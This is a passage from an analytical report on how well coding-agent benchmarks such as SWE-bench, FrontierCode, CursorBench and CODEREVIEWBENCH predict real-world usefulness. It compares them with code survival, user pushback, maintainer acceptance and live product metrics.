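Logs of real sessions record what happened to an agent's work, though each measure covers only part of what users care about. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. The figure is 65.4% excluding code that the agent itself rewrote. Developers deleted most of the lost code without committing it.

Survival reflects what developers did, so it doesn't depend on anyone's rating of the code. But because it counts lines, one long generated file outweighs a dozen careful repairs. If an agent writes a script to diagnose a bug and the developer sensibly discards it, the script presumably counts as a loss.

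How much of an agent's code survives also depends on how closely developers check it. In vibe coding sessions, 65.0% of the agent's code survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote committed code. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the jointly written ones. Developers may keep more of an agent's code because they check less of it.

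Users push back or interrupt in about half of all turns. This rate reflects friction that tests of the finished code cannot reveal, such as having to explain the same thing twice. It also includes objections the agent could not have prevented because the user had changed their mind, and it misses people who fix the code themselves or give up without complaining.

The success ratings look much better. A language model read each conversation with a summary of the agent's actions and rated the session from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Human annotators rated 88 of a sample of 100 sessions at 50 or higher, so the model's ratings probably aren't inflated. However, 50 is a low bar, and a rating based on the conversation can't reflect bugs that nobody noticed until after the session.

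Frequent pushback and high ratings can occur together because an agent usually gets several chances. The dataset averages about 13 prompts per session. If each attempt at a job satisfied the user half the time, regardless of earlier attempts, then 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of jobs would succeed within three attempts. (This equals the share of well-rated sessions only by coincidence.) The same agent would score 50% on a benchmark that allows one attempt, and the difference is the work that users put into correcting the agent.

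The ratings also leave out many of the sessions that developers abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a zero, the mean rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. Under the same assumptions, the share of sessions rated 50 or higher would fall from 87.5% to 70%.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Acceptance by a project's maintainers is a stricter standard than a user's satisfaction. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by agents, without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks, and 265 of the changes had passed the hidden tests.

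Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the hidden tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

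The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor code quality. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks (61, 60 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have solved many of the problems, and newer models may do better. A maintainer has to look after the code for years, so they may reject a change that the person who reported the bug would happily use.

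The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found acceptable ones for only one issue. OpenAI found flawed tests in many SWE-bench Verified tasks, but it had examined tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, where bad tests are most likely to turn up. Tests from a pull request can be too strict because, as OpenAI explains, developers write them to check one specific change. This is a bigger problem with degraded tasks, where agents' solutions vary more, so METR's finding that few failing changes were acceptable may not carry over. To find out, maintainers would have to review changes that agents wrote from degraded requests.

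*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark meant to apply maintainers' standards automatically. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of 36 open-source repositories write 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them. Tests and language models then apply the criteria, so no maintainer reviews the individual changes. A change that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. One grading tool uses a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's choice of function names or error messages. This reduces the risk of failing a good solution over a detail the request didn't specify.

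In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first with the new function and wrote the rest directly to the same output. The program behaves the same, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the lines will end up in different places. The maintainers treat this as a blocker, though ordinary tests of the program's output would miss it.

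Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added more criteria for thoroughness. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a closely related part, the agent should find and fix both. An agent can infer such requirements from the prompt and the code, so it loses points for not looking hard enough. Many degraded tasks instead penalize an agent for lacking a fact it could not look up.

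Eight models have published scores on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came first and second on both, but SWE-2 fell from third to sixth. The rankings were similar overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28. Besides introducing new criteria, Cognition made the tasks larger and took them from more repositories, so the new criteria may not have caused these changes.

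### Comparing benchmark rankings with live use

Cursor makes the most direct claim about coding agents, saying that CursorBench rankings follow the company's live measurements more closely than public benchmarks do. Jain supports this with a chart but gives no correlation coefficient, and describes the live measurements only as a set of signals about interaction and output quality. This makes it hard to judge how strong the agreement is.

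Cursor also refreshes the benchmark every few months to keep up with how developers use agents, so some of the agreement could come from adjusting the benchmark to fit what the company already knew about live use. A better test would be to freeze the benchmark and then see whether it correctly ranks models released later.

In its Composer 2 report, Cursor gives four reasons why public benchmark scores correlate "only loosely" with usefulness. The benchmarks cover too narrow a range of work, their prompts specify too much, models may have seen the solutions in training, and the grading ignores things such as readability, cost and how the agent behaves during a session. Removing details from the prompts addresses only the second problem.

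Cursor gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 as an example of a misleading comparison. The models scored 73.3% and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified but were further apart on broader tests. Nate Schmidt, who maintains Cursor's evaluations, also recalls in Anthropic's promotional article that public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions to models. His account adds little independent support because it comes from Cursor too.

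Epoch AI has found that models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ greatly in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

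A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an average of 65% for both leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, OpenAI's newer model had moved up the index without getting better at Epoch's work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, so the results are weak evidence about programming, but they do show the risk of using a broad score to choose a model for a specific job.

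An overall benchmark score can rank models differently from a software engineering score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A team choosing between the two for a coding agent by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

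### What code review tools show about rankings and updates

The best published comparison between a benchmark and live use concerns code review tools, which comment on proposed changes instead of writing code from a request. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures these tools both in live use and on a benchmark. The live measure uses more than 500,000 merged pull requests on GitHub and counts a tool's suggestion as useful if the developer acted on it. The benchmark uses 50 pull requests in which experts identified the problems that a good reviewer should find.

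Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful, and recall is the share of the relevant problems it found. F1 combines the two into one score that is high only if both are high. Across the 11 tools with both kinds of score, the correlation was 0.69 for the precision rankings but −0.05, essentially zero, for the F1 rankings.

Suppose a pull request has ten real problems, and the developer cares about only three of them. One tool reports only those three and another reports all ten, so every comment from both tools is correct. In live use, the first tool has perfect precision and recall, while the second has a precision of 30% and an F1 of 46%. The benchmark reverses the F1 ranking because the experts' list includes all ten problems, which gives the second tool a perfect F1 and the first 46%.

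Coding benchmarks may have a similar weakness, since hidden tests can check details that the requester didn't care about. An agent that gets everything important right but misses one of these details then ranks below one that happens to pass every test.

Even the agreement on precision is uncertain, because with only 11 tools the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. In more than half of the pull requests, nobody did anything after the tool's review. Zhang and colleagues exclude these because it is unclear whether the suggestions were useless or the developer never read them. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools are in it.

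The results for product updates are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in the tools' live F1 scores and found five with benchmark results from both before and after. In all five, the benchmark score moved in the same direction as the live score. If the directions matched only by chance, the probability of this would be 1 in 32. Benchmark F1 therefore tracked changes in a single tool, even though it was no use for ranking different tools. This makes sense because a tool that comments on everything will usually still do so after an update, which affects both scores in much the same way.

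But the researchers started from changes in live use, so they didn't test how often a higher benchmark score leads to no improvement for users. GitHub has published one case that started from a benchmark gain. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub found that combining several independent reviews into one raised its Copilot reviewer's benchmark scores, then tested the change on real users. The share of comments that led to code changes rose by 8% relative to the existing version, and the cost per review fell by 8%. This is one success that GitHub chose to publish, and the company still treats tests with users as the final measure.

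### The same agents in all three settings

None of these studies scores the same agents on degraded tasks, on natural requests and in live use. SWE-chat can't provide this comparison, because developers chose their own agents and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. If people give their hardest work to the agent they trust most, the best agent could have the lowest survival rate.

A proper study would assign agents to users at random and include many agents. With only seven models, as in RealSWE, a Spearman correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Companies such as Cursor are best placed to run such a study because they offer many models and already run controlled experiments on live traffic. In one experiment, Cursor removed an agent's tool for searching code by meaning to find out where it mattered most. The same method could test whether an agent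 that asks more questions on degraded tasks also helps real users. The company would give that agent to half of its users and compare how often each group pushes back, keeps the code or gives up.

The evidence so far gives some support to comparing agents on degraded tasks, if the differences in score are large and the agents can mostly find or infer what is missing. In RealSWE, where agents could largely do so, only one model changed places relative to the others. A lead of two or three points is too small to rely on, especially when deleting different details could reverse it.

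These studies provide no way to convert a score on degraded tasks into a success rate in daily use. Strict tests and the lack of a second attempt make agents look worse than they are in use, while tests that ignore code quality make them look better. These errors may partly cancel out, but none of the studies measured both on the same tasks, so it isn't clear whether the score is too low or too high. An agent that resolves 40% of degraded tasks might satisfy most of its users after a correction or two and still write code that a maintainer would often reject.
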